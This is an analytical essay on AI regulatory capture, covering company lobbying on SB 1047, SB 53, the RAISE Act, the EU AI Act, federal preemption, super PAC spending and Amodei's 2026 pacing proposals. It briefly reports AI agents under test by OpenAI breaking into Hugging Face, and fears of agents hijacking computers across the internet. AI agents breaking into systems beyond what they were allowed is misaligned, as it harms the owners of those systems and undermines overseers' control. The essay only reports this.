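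An "instance" is also much less than capture as Wei and colleagues define it, because an instance doesn't require a policy outcome. A company that breaks copyright law has captured a regulator only if its influence is the reason nobody enforces the law. The grantmakers Wei and colleagues interviewed described how Facebook let advertisers target housing advertisements by race. They said authorities had sometimes let such violations continue for ten years, partly because they did not understand the technology. Each year without enforcement made the next one seem more normal. Influence can prevent enforcement, but a news report of a violation can't show whether influence, ignorance or a slow court was responsible.

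Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or to link the mechanisms to outcomes. They nevertheless conclude by calling on policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. In their summary on the lab's website, they describe all 100 articles as published around the four events, although they selected only 75 that way. The study is most useful as a catalogue of tactics and arguments, and is poor evidence of how often companies use them or how often they succeed.

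### Safety work as a reason not to legislate

Safety could also serve a company's interests without warnings of extinction. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety research and testing to head off binding rules. Both hold positions at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which researches AI safety, so their argument isn't simply an attack from the ethics camp.

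Yew and Judge build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that programmers could use code to reduce the burden of obeying the law. The code might help people avoid an existing law, as file-sharing networks did with copyright. Wu wrote that people could also reduce this burden by changing the law, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technology can help change the law too.

The examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard arranged to compare encrypted data so Google could learn whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought something in a shop. Encryption protected the customers' details, but it also supported the argument that the companies were no longer handling personal data and so privacy law didn't apply. In 2021 Google told the EU that developers who used certain privacy technologies would be unable to prove that their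 training data met the standards in the draft AI Act.

Yew and Judge compare changing the law to *backburning*, in which firefighters do a controlled burn of a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing to burn there. A company that fears regulation can similarly set up its own safety framework first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks in which they promise stronger precautions if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

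Yew and Judge see a circular argument here. Companies describe the tests as rigorous when defending these promises, but describe the science of testing as too young when a legislature considers binding rules. OpenAI told the American government in 2023 that the science was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. In a 2024 letter about a California bill, Amodei also called the science "nascent" and said this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary promises look more credible, and Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have helped pay for some of it through a fund for independent researchers who study how to evaluate frontier models.

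The two statements can both be true, though. A test may be good enough for a developer who can replace it next month but too crude for a law that takes years to amend. A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish and follow a testing plan without specifying the tests. The immaturity of the science is therefore a fair objection to laws that specify tests, but it is a poor reason to reject laws that only require a plan, and only using it in that second way would help a company capture policy.

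Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts free and open-source systems unless they fall under certain provisions, such as those for high-risk uses. An industry alliance that includes Meta and IBM sought exceptions for open models in California. These requests fit the entry-barrier theory badly because, although they came from very large companies, an exemption for open models would also help the small developers who build on them.

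Yew and Judge's example from alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is less convincing. In Anthropic's method of Constitutional AI, one model checks another's answers against written principles. The European Parliament's archive unit wrote that the method "ensures" an AI system follows those principles. Yew and Judge worry that such language makes human oversight seem unnecessary and makes it unclear who is liable when something goes wrong. But their example shows only that an archive described the method overconfidently, not that the law changed.

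Yew and Judge do not say that any of these techniques fail to make AI safer. They give examples instead of a count, so a reader can't tell how often companies have used safety work to argue for binding rules. Their theory is also hard to refute, because a company that tests its models can look as if it is trying to avoid regulation, while one that doesn't is plainly negligent. A company's response to a proposal to make its own tests compulsory is a better guide. An objection would support Yew and Judge's explanation, while agreement would better fit the former congressional staffer's explanation that large companies want the law to require what they already do.

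This is still the most plausible way to connect talk of safety with weakening capture. A company might tell a legislature that the danger is real, that only experts understand it, and that its own experts are already dealing with it. The company would then be using the warning to ask for trust instead of a licence. But Yew and Judge's examples concern tests, open release and technical methods, and include no case in which a warning of extinction led lawmakers to accept weaker rules.

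### Which form of capture the evidence favours

The interviews, the news reports and Yew and Judge's examples all point to capture that weakens regulation. The researchers have different allegiances. RAND, a research organisation whose work includes threats to civilization, funded Wei and colleagues, while the MacArthur Foundation and other supporters of work on present harms fund Birhane's laboratory. The researchers would probably disagree about how much attention extinction risk deserves, yet they describe companies that mostly want fewer obligations.

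They share a suspicion of industry, however, which may have influenced what they looked for. Birhane and colleagues' list has no entry for a company that supports a strict law to burden its competitors. An annotator could have recorded such a case only under a broader entry, such as lobbying. A team of accelerationists might have put licensing at the top of its list and found more examples of it.

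Wei and colleagues' interviews are less open to this objection. They define capture to include both forms, sought out people with different politics, and list high barriers to entry among the bad outcomes in the longer version of their article. The experts could easily have raised the subject, and few did. But none of them was working for a frontier AI company, where they might have heard executives discuss how a rule would affect a rival.

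General descriptions of an industry also can't show whether a company attempted both forms of capture in the same law. The only evidence would be what the company asked lawmakers to add to a particular bill and what it asked them to remove.

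## What AI companies asked lawmakers for, and what they spent

OpenAI asked for nearly opposite things in Washington and Brussels. Its chief executive proposed licensing the most powerful AI systems in the US, while its staff sought relief from a draft EU law.

### A licence in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could take a licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. He also asked senators not to slow down start-ups and open-source projects. In a post on the governance of superintelligence that month, OpenAI likewise said that developers below "a significant capability threshold" should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

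This exemption weakens the charge that OpenAI wanted to shut out newcomers, since a company that sold only weaker models would never have needed a licence. It doesn't refute the charge, because any company that hoped to overtake OpenAI would eventually have had to apply for one. The post also called for an international agency to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. People who argue that existential risk distracts from present harms could fairly quote that passage.

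*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on documents released under freedom of information, including European Commission records and a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022. The draft AI Act placed strict duties, including traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk just because someone could use them in a risky way. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", it wrote. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, and wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that used a model for a risky purpose. Laufer and colleagues' model shows why a large developer might prefer that arrangement.

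OpenAI also had some narrower requests:

- It wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work.
- It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.
- It wanted permission to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

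The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and created a separate category for "foundation models", with fewer duties. OpenAI told TIME it had supported the new category. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the campaign group Access Now, said an exemption added after OpenAI's paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Others made similar requests, so the documents can't show how much OpenAI influenced the result.

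The timing makes the contrast with Washington less stark, since OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before Altman's testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT. Someone could consistently believe that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that a much stronger successor would need a licence. But the company was still criticising the AI Act in May 2023, when Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, a remark he soon withdrew. Together, its requests would have meant strict rules for future systems and light ones for the products it was selling.

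The licence never became law, and Altman stopped asking for it. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that regulation must not leave American AI "slowed down". He also said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for the country's lead. A company that wanted a licence as a barrier to entry would have had more reason to press for one in 2025, when it had many more competitors. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI said that a federal framework should deal with frontier risks without "entrenching incumbents".

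The 2023 proposal is therefore the best example of a request that could have led to entry-barrier capture, but it produced no rule. In Europe, OpenAI lobbied for weaker rules, and legislators gave it much of what it wanted.

### Casado's warning to the Senate

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, submitted a statement to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, predicted that calls for restraint and licensing would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit" at the expense of start-ups. He also argued that unproven fears could draw resources away from cybersecurity and protecting consumers' data.

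His concern about licensing had a basis, because Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing scheme that September. But much of the statement is about a prohibition on open-source AI, and he doesn't name a bill that would have imposed one. He also accused other people of arguing without evidence, but made a serious error himself when he told the senators that the AI industry had "solved" the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. The industry had not solved it, and researchers still can't fully explain the behaviour of large models.

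Casado asked for hardly any new obligations, even for the large companies he expected to abuse such rules. Fear of entry-barrier capture can thus become an argument for no rules at all, which would suit those same companies. His firm had interests on both sides, since it invests in start-ups and holds a large stake in OpenAI.

### Europe's fight over general-purpose models

Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, used the same argument more successfully. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, a position Mistral had lobbied hard for. Its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister who held shares in the company, warned that the rules could kill it. The German developer Aleph Alpha also lobbied against the rules.

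The December 2023 compromise kept binding rules but made them lighter for most developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must supply some documentation, with exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations have extra duties, including safety testing and incident reporting. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed legislators who had heard that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American technology companies.

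The dispute then moved to the code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the law. The final code requires signatories to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Protections for human rights became optional, as Birhane and colleagues complain.

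The code gives some support to the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, since catastrophic risks kept their place in it while many present harms lost theirs. It is weaker evidence that such talk caused the difference, because companies wanted a shorter list of duties, and a few severe dangers are easier to test for than every possible effect on human rights. Overall, the European episode fits the pattern of capture that weakens regulation, though unusually, a small company did some of the most effective lobbying.

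### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the clearest test of how companies would respond to a strict safety law. In its final form, the bill covered a model only if training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Someone who adapted another company's covered model would have become responsible for the new version only after spending more than $10 million on computing, so a small business that built on a free model would have had no duties.

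The developer of a covered model had to:

- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted copy
- protect the model against theft
- keep the ability to shut down every copy under its control
- hold back the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
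- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours

The bill also protected whistleblowers and allowed the state's attorney general to sue. A first fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million if that computing cost $1 billion.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Wiener replied that Kwon hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill, and that companies couldn't avoid it by leaving California because it applied to anyone doing business in the state. Two former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed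 it when legislators proposed some.

Google opposed the bill too. Meta's letter focused on open-weight models. The company argued that developers would stop releasing them if they were held responsible for what others later did with them, and that the bill relied on safety standards that didn't yet exist. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer complained that the thresholds were arbitrary and would burden start-ups. The objection about start-ups was weak in 2024, when hardly any could spend $100 million on training a model, but training budgets were rising fast.

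Anthropic took a middle course, writing in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to rely mainly on holding companies responsible after a catastrophe, instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand. Wiener accepted many of its suggestions in August. The amended bill dropped the agency and the criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety, and it removed most of the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm occurred. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

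Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also asked Newsom to sign it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, regardless of whether a company used the model in a high-risk setting.

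Newsom's main objection was nearly the opposite of the start-up investors' objection. He criticised the threshold that exempted small developers, and covering dangerous small models to satisfy him would have imposed costs on many more small developers.

SB 1047 does not fit entry-barrier capture well. Three of the large companies that an entry barrier should have favoured fought the bill alongside start-up investors, and the August amendments made compliance cheaper for the large companies. This looks like companies weakening regulation, but it is harder to say whether it amounted to capture. Nancy Pelosi, several other California Democrats in Congress and some academics also opposed the bill, so Newsom might have vetoed it without pressure from the companies. People also still disagree about whether the law would have served the public.

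### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom appointed a group of experts after the veto, and their June 2025 report recommended that the state require more openness from developers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on that recommendation. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. It barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she got the legislature to agree to rewrite much of it on the model of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

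| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Anyone training a model with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | Those training with over 10²⁶ operations and earning over $500 million a year | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Required | Required and public | Required and public |
| Duty to hold back a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
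| Shutdown ability | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computing | $1 million | $1 million |

The new laws kept some useful parts of the old bill. Under SB 53, a company that ignores its published safety plan breaks the law, which it would not do by breaking a voluntary promise. The law also protects employees from being fired for reporting serious dangers. New York set up an office to oversee the developers. But legislators dropped the provisions that would have burdened large developers most, including outside audits, which an earlier version of SB 53 would have required from 2030.

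Companies found the result much easier to accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had agreed to similar federal or European ones. After he signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed the prospect of consistency with federal rules, and Meta called the law a positive step. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of New York's law after Hochul signed it, but repeated that they wanted a federal one.

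The table shows the main positions. A dash means that the company took no prominent public position.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | 2025 moratorium on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought an alternative way to comply, later positive | Positive after signing | Wanted federal rules to override state ones |
| Google | Opposed | Trade groups it belongs to opposed | Trade groups it belongs to opposed | For |
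| Meta | Opposed | Positive after signing | An alliance it co-founded objected | For |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then mildly favourable | Endorsed | Criticised a draft, positive after signing | Against |
| Elon Musk and xAI | Favourable | – | – | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical | Its super PAC attacked the sponsor | For |

The large developers' late approval is weak evidence that they wanted a barrier to entry, because both laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from the main duties. It fits better with a former congressional staffer's suggestion to Wei and colleagues that large companies may be happy for the law to require what they already do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been publishing safety frameworks for over a year before SB 53 required them to.

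### Overriding the states

Many of these companies would have preferred no state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon pressed senators to keep the moratorium, according to the Financial Times. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times, calling it far too blunt.

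On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, played a central part in defeating it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Supporters tried again by attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, but this also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

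President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but by May several other parts of the order had stalled, including the Commerce Department's list of offending laws, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

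An executive order can pressure a state, though it can't repeal the state's laws. xAI and the Justice Department went to court over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The case is one of the better examples of a law on present harms being weakened. It also shows that Musk could favour a bill on catastrophic risk while his company fought a law on discrimination.

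In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the framework would also stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their products. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and the safety of children.

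Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, made a more balanced offer. Their June 2026 draft would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours.

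Brennan, Kak and Myers West had feared that Congress would require some basic disclosures and forbid states to ask for more. This draft restricted the states, but its audits went well beyond anything in California's or New York's law. Whether it weakened regulation overall would have depended on how strict the auditors were and what the states would otherwise have passed in those three years.

The draft was later split into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed *floor preemption*, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this as a setback for the industry,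 because companies would still face different rules in different states. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law to override state AI laws. Democrats had just won both chambers, which made a broad moratorium less likely. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argued on 1 December that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. He has a point about laws that reach small businesses, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties only on very large companies.

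The 2025 moratorium fits weakening capture better than any other request in this record. It would have removed state rules for ten years without replacing them with federal ones. But it failed by 98 votes, so it was only an attempt at capture.

### Lobbying budgets

Federal lobbying reports give some idea of how much effort companies put into these requests. When LeCun accused the heads of rival companies of lobbying in October 2023, his own employer, Meta, was the biggest spender among the technology companies. It had spent $5.1 million in the previous three months and Google $3 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Anthropic, which first registered to lobby that year, had spent at least $50,000. OpenAI reported about $260,000 for the whole of 2023. These reports leave out much, including Altman's meetings with foreign heads of government, but they give little support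 to the idea that the companies warning of extinction outspent everyone else.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since increased their lobbying budgets quickly. Each spent about $3 million in 2025, compared with about $26 million for Meta, which also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's safety. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. From July to September, they spent another $1.53 million and $2.11 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Over those nine months, Anthropic, the company best known for its warnings about AI, spent $5.64 million, about 50% more than the $3.75 million spent by OpenAI, its main rival.

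Lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not what it wanted. Anthropic's included child safety, export controls on chips and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's covered copyright, safety oversight and cybersecurity tests for advanced models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). OpenAI also sought protection from antitrust law for sharing information with competitors. Depending on how Congress wrote it, such protection could help companies warn each other about a dangerous flaw or coordinate against everyone else.

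The Financial Times attributed the increase partly to companies' efforts to stop tougher regulation. In the same story, summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said the companies also wanted an industrial policy that would support them. By then the government was considering whether to vet new models before release, which would have been the closest thing yet to the licence Altman proposed in 2023. Companies that wanted a licence to protect them from competitors would have had good reason to campaign for one then.

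### The super PACs

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections through *super PACs*, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. By September 2026 it had raised $125 million from donors such as Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). OpenAI says it is independent of the group, but the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it.

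Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta had set up a separate super PAC, partly to resist state AI regulation. The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

On the other side, a network called Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The gift can still increase election spending, because paying for the nonprofit's other work lets it spend more of its remaining money on candidates. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

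The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, much of it on advertisements attacking his past work for the data company Palantir. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%, with most of the votes counted.

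It is hard to tell whether the money decided the result. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* suggests that the attacks may have made Bores better known. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the big AI companies.

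Leading the Future may have attacked Assemblyman Bores mainly to make other legislators think twice about sponsoring AI bills. The cryptocurrency industry's spending had a similar effect in 2024, when a super PAC it funded spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, and members of Congress became wary of opposing the industry. But Brown won a Senate seat again in November 2026, and the attack on Bores doesn't seem to have deterred other legislators.

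| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter rules |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Other counts are lower. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found $79 million of spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate seats. The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. In South Carolina's Senate race, where support mattered more, super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on a Republican who lost. Voters also elected Scott Wiener, who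 wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, to Congress. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The aims of Leading the Future's campaign fit the definition of weakening capture, though the campaign hasn't produced the national law its donors want. Its supporters could answer that state laws hurt start-ups, but that is a weak defence of the attack on Bores, whose law places its duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

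### The hard case of Anthropic

Anthropic supported state laws that its competitors disliked, opposed the moratorium, and paid for a campaign for stricter rules. A company that only wanted weak regulation could have joined Leading the Future, or done nothing and let others pay. David Sacks and other critics see this record as an attempt at regulatory capture through barriers to entry.

The laws that Anthropic endorsed are poorly suited to keeping out new competitors. Their thresholds exempt almost every newcomer, and they neither require a licence nor limit open-weight models. Anthropic had the most influence on SB 1047, and it asked legislators to remove the new agency from that bill, which a company trying to keep out competitors should have wanted to keep. Its co-founder Jack Clark also criticised the draft RAISE Act in June 2025 because the bill's fines could endanger smaller companies.

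Raising rivals' costs is a better explanation if the rivals are other large companies, but Anthropic can't have gained much on them through SB 53. The bill added little to Anthropic's costs because it had published a safety framework in 2023, but Google and OpenAI had frameworks too, and a maximum fine of $1 million would barely affect any of them.

Export controls on advanced chips fit the theory much better. Anthropic has long campaigned for tighter limits on sales to China, whose companies make the strongest open-weight models. Those limits cost Anthropic almost nothing and could slow some of its most important competitors for years. Yandle's bootleggers needed a rule that shut down their competitors, and export controls come close to doing that. Many people with no stake in an AI company support the controls for national security reasons, so Anthropic may well do the same.

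The SB 1047 letters also fit weakening capture to some extent. Anthropic helped remove the bill's provisions for enforcement before harm occurs, and the law it later endorsed included no audits and no power to stop a release. Calling this a captured outcome would be too harsh, because California might have had no frontier law without the changes. Still, a company gives up little by endorsing rules it already follows. Support for mandatory outside audits with full access to its systems would be better evidence that Anthropic wants rules that bind it.

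## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI development

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, admitted he was afraid of where the technology was heading. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a rush of state AI laws that was hurting start-ups.

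Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense. He also wrote that Anthropic had argued for the exemption in California's SB 53 for companies with revenue below $500 million. The exemption is a good answer to Sacks. The point about customers is weaker, because a start-up that trains its own frontier model competes with Anthropic.

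Eleven months later Amodei asked for much more than SB 53, and Sacks repeated the charge in a post that Townhall (2026) reprinted.

### A resignation and an essay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Other companies, including Anthropic, disclosed milder incidents. Employees of several AI companies signed an open letter that month about building the means to slow AI development. Amodei and other Anthropic founders also signed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

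The subject reached a mass audience on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade.

The conservative columnist Erick Erickson suspected that Coxon's post was part of a campaign. He wrote in Townhall that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months at most, and that the Wall Street Journal had published the story 18 minutes before Coxon posted. The first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people whose groups received money through a fund that directs the donations of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. The timing suggests that Coxon planned the publicity, but people who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper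 first. It doesn't show that Anthropic was involved, and as Kantrowitz argued, the episode could have hurt the company's upcoming share sale.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Altman and Musk endorsed it the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it. Altman promised that OpenAI would let in outside evaluators too. Musk's support was more limited. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, which was what companies do with their models before release.

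The governments that would have had to cooperate were hostile. Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

### What Amodei proposed

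In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

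He did not ask companies to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He wrote that spending an extra year or two studying current models could now greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how such a limit might work: a model that could break into computers at a set success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued developing it. Finally, democratic governments would try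 to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The fullest account of the outline is InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The table lists his five rules, the companies each rule would probably burden most, and those it might help.

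| Rule | What the law would require | Who would bear most of the cost | Who might gain besides the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it | Developers that don't do this yet | Anthropic, which has started doing it |
| Outside testing | Government agencies or licensed testers examine the most advanced models | Developers with nothing to sell while they wait | Testing firms, and companies with older models on sale |
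| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company with employee-like access | Companies with valuable secrets or bad habits | METR and similar groups, and Anthropic if its rivals must match it |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass before a more capable model helps improve future ones | The company with the strongest model | Possibly the companies just behind it |
| Pacing | The government can block training or use if a model passes set limits and its safeguards haven't kept up | Companies with weak safeguards, and open-weight developers | Companies with large safety teams |

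Most of these rules would cost Anthropic less than they would cost its competitors, because it already does some of what they require. That fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. But the power to block a model would affect Anthropic and OpenAI first, since they would be the first to reach the limits. Supporting such a rule would be a big risk for a company that only wanted to hold back smaller competitors, particularly if it was already in a legal fight with the government that would enforce the rule, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon.

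Who would gain from the waiting period depends on which models it covers. Suppose the leading company finishes a model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 May. If every model above a fixed level of ability must wait 90 days, the leader can use its model for research from 1 April and the rival from 30 July, so the leader keeps its four-month advantage. If only models stronger than any before them must wait, the rival can use its model from 1 May and the advantage shrinks to one month, so a self-interested leader would prefer the fixed level.

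Risk assessment might require very little of anyone. The newsletter essay *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* is sympathetic to the idea but identifies no way for a law to stop xAI, Meta, or even Anthropic from gaming it. It notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that the company takes more seriously.

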